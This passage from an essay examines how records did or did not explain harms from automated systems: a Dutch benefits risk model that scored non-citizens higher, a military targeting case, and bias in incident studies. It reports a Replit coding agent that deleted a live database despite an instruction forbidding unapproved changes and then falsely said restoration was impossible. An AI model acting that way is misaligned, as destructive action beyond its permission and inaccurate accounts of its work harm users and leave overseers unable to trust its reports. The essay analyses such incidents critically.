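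Crash data can also clear a company. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### A risk score that parents could not see

Everyone involved in a crash knows that it happened. The parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal knew that the tax authorities had stopped their payments, but not that a computer had selected them.

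From 2013 the Dutch authorities used a model to estimate which applications for childcare benefits were likely to be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the model scored each application on several dozen risk factors. The model approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it got higher scores.

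The official who reviewed an application could not see why its score was high, and parents had even less information. The authorities asked parents for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing. They could demand immediate repayment of years of benefits because of a missing signature. They automatically labelled parents who owed more than €3,000 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, so these parents could not pay in instalments, and families lost jobs and homes.

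The authorities also had a reason not to look for mistakes, because they had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of the checks.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials reviewed every application scoring above 80 in a given month, and that an applicant scored 82, including five points for her nationality. A list of her points would have shown that a Dutch citizen with the same application would have scored 77 and avoided the review, and she could have taken that list to court. Because the model adjusted itself as it received new data, the authorities would also have had to keep the version that scored her.

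The Dutch Data Protection Authority did not officially establish that nationality had been a factor until July 2020, seven years after the model was introduced. The authority had the legal power to demand the evidence, whereas journalists and members of parliament had requested information without success. Its finding established how the model worked in general, but Amnesty International's account does not show in how many individual cases nationality was decisive.

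The cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte also led the next one. The government promised at least €30,000 to each wrongly accused parent. By June 2021, 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received compensation.

Amnesty International argues that the discrimination would have come to light sooner if the tax authority had been more open. This is plausible, because the same model kept scoring new families for years. But better records would not have prevented the whole scandal. Amnesty does not blame all the harm on the model, and the harsh repayment rules would have ruined families even if an official had picked them by hand.

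### An agent's account and the database

Unlike a car or a risk model, an AI agent can describe its own actions in plain language. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, even though he had told it not to change anything without his permission. Lemkin posted parts of his exchange with the agent on X.

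The agent's account mixed true and false statements. It wrote that it had deleted the data and ignored Lemkin's instructions, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. The agent also wrote that nobody could restore the database because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway, and the restoration worked. If he had trusted the agent's account, he would have given up data that the platform still had.

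The agent also said it had "panicked" when a query returned no results. Nobody could confirm or refute this from the database or its backups. When a language model explains its earlier behaviour, it writes a plausible continuation of the conversation and may have no access to what caused the behaviour. An exact replay might reveal the cause, but only if Replit kept the records needed for it.

Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund, promised an internal review and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. The separation is the most useful of these steps because it works even if an agent ignores its instructions and misreports what it did. The public knows the case mainly from Lemkin's posts and Masad's reply, so outsiders can't check the full sequence of events against Replit's logs.

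### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives a UN mission's count of 157 deaths. The role of AI is disputed. Bloomberg reported that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had recommended the site. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

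The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It presumably holds the records that could settle the dispute: what Maven recommended, how old the images were, who approved the target and how long that person spent on it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Such an approval would mean little if the person had only seconds to check an outdated image.

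Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If a customer keeps evidence secret, its supplier may therefore be unable to provide it.

The EU's logging duties exclude military systems. The commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. It reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran.

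### Did the records prevent harm?

| Incident | Main records and who held them | What they settled | What stayed unknown | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Driving data (Uber), motion data (Volvo), viewing history (streaming companies) | Why the car did not brake for Herzberg | Whether Volvo's own system would have saved her | The operator, in a criminal court |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Crash snapshot (Tesla, and the police without knowing it) | What the car detected and planned | Who tried to delete Tesla's copy, and why | The driver settled; Tesla is appealing |
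| Dutch benefits | Risk factors and scores (tax authorities) | That nationality raised scores | In which cases it was decisive | The cabinet resigned; the state pays compensation |
| Replit | Database and backups (Replit), messages (Lemkin) | That the data could be restored | Why the agent deleted it | Replit apologised |
| Minab | Targeting records (presumably the Pentagon) | Nothing in public | The role of AI | No official finding by 26 November 2026 |

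In the Tempe, Tesla and Dutch cases, records explained the harm only after it had happened. In the Minab case, they have not yet explained it publicly. Replit's backups let Lemkin undo the damage because they were spare copies of the data, not because they served as evidence.

The NTSB found that Uber could have checked its in-car footage to see whether operators were watching the road, but rarely did. On the night of the crash, the operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg one lap later. One night's footage does not show that she had done this before. Nobody could have read the driving data and intervened in the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact, but regular checks of the footage might have caught inattentive operators before anyone died.

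The Dutch authorities had far more time to act because their model repeated the same discrimination for years. An inspection in 2014 could have spared families who applied in 2015. Records are most likely to prevent harm when a fault recurs or warning signs appear well before the harm, and when someone has both access to the records and a reason to check them.

Companies can also use the explanation of one accident to prevent others. Uber addressed the faults that the data revealed by changing its software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. According to Fortune (2019), Uber claimed that the new version would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

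Three years after the Dutch cabinet fell, the country's data protection authority warned that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms and that very little had changed, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

Who controlled the records mattered as much as whether they existed. Tesla had the snapshot for years without producing it, and the plaintiffs got access only because the police had kept a second copy. Future plaintiffs may not be able to get data this way. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today.

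### Incidents that nobody studies

Cases like these can show how a record helped, but they can't be used to estimate how often records help. An incident usually becomes a well-documented case because somebody found good evidence. Suppose 100 AI systems cause serious harm, and only 20 leave usable records. If investigators write up 18 of those 20 but only four of the other 80, then 18 of the 22 published cases, or 82%, will involve usable records. A reader of those reports would conclude that usable records are normally available, although they were missing in 80% of the incidents.

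The Florida crash nearly became a case in which the records were missing. If the highway patrol had thrown away the car's computer, the plaintiffs would have gone to trial without the snapshot, and Tesla might still believe it never received one. If the plaintiffs had accepted the confidential settlement they say Tesla offered, the public might never have heard of the dispute. Tesla has settled at least four other cases before trial.

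Case reports leave out harms that records prevented, as well as harms that nobody could trace. If an engineer notices a fault in a log and fixes it before anyone gets hurt, there is no victim, lawsuit or official report. These two omissions bias the evidence in opposite directions, so a collection of incidents can't show whether auditability prevents more or less harm than the cases suggest.

Compulsory reporting only partly solves the problem. Since 2021, US regulators have required manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. But a manufacturer whose cars automatically send crash data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so its better records can make its cars appear more dangerous.
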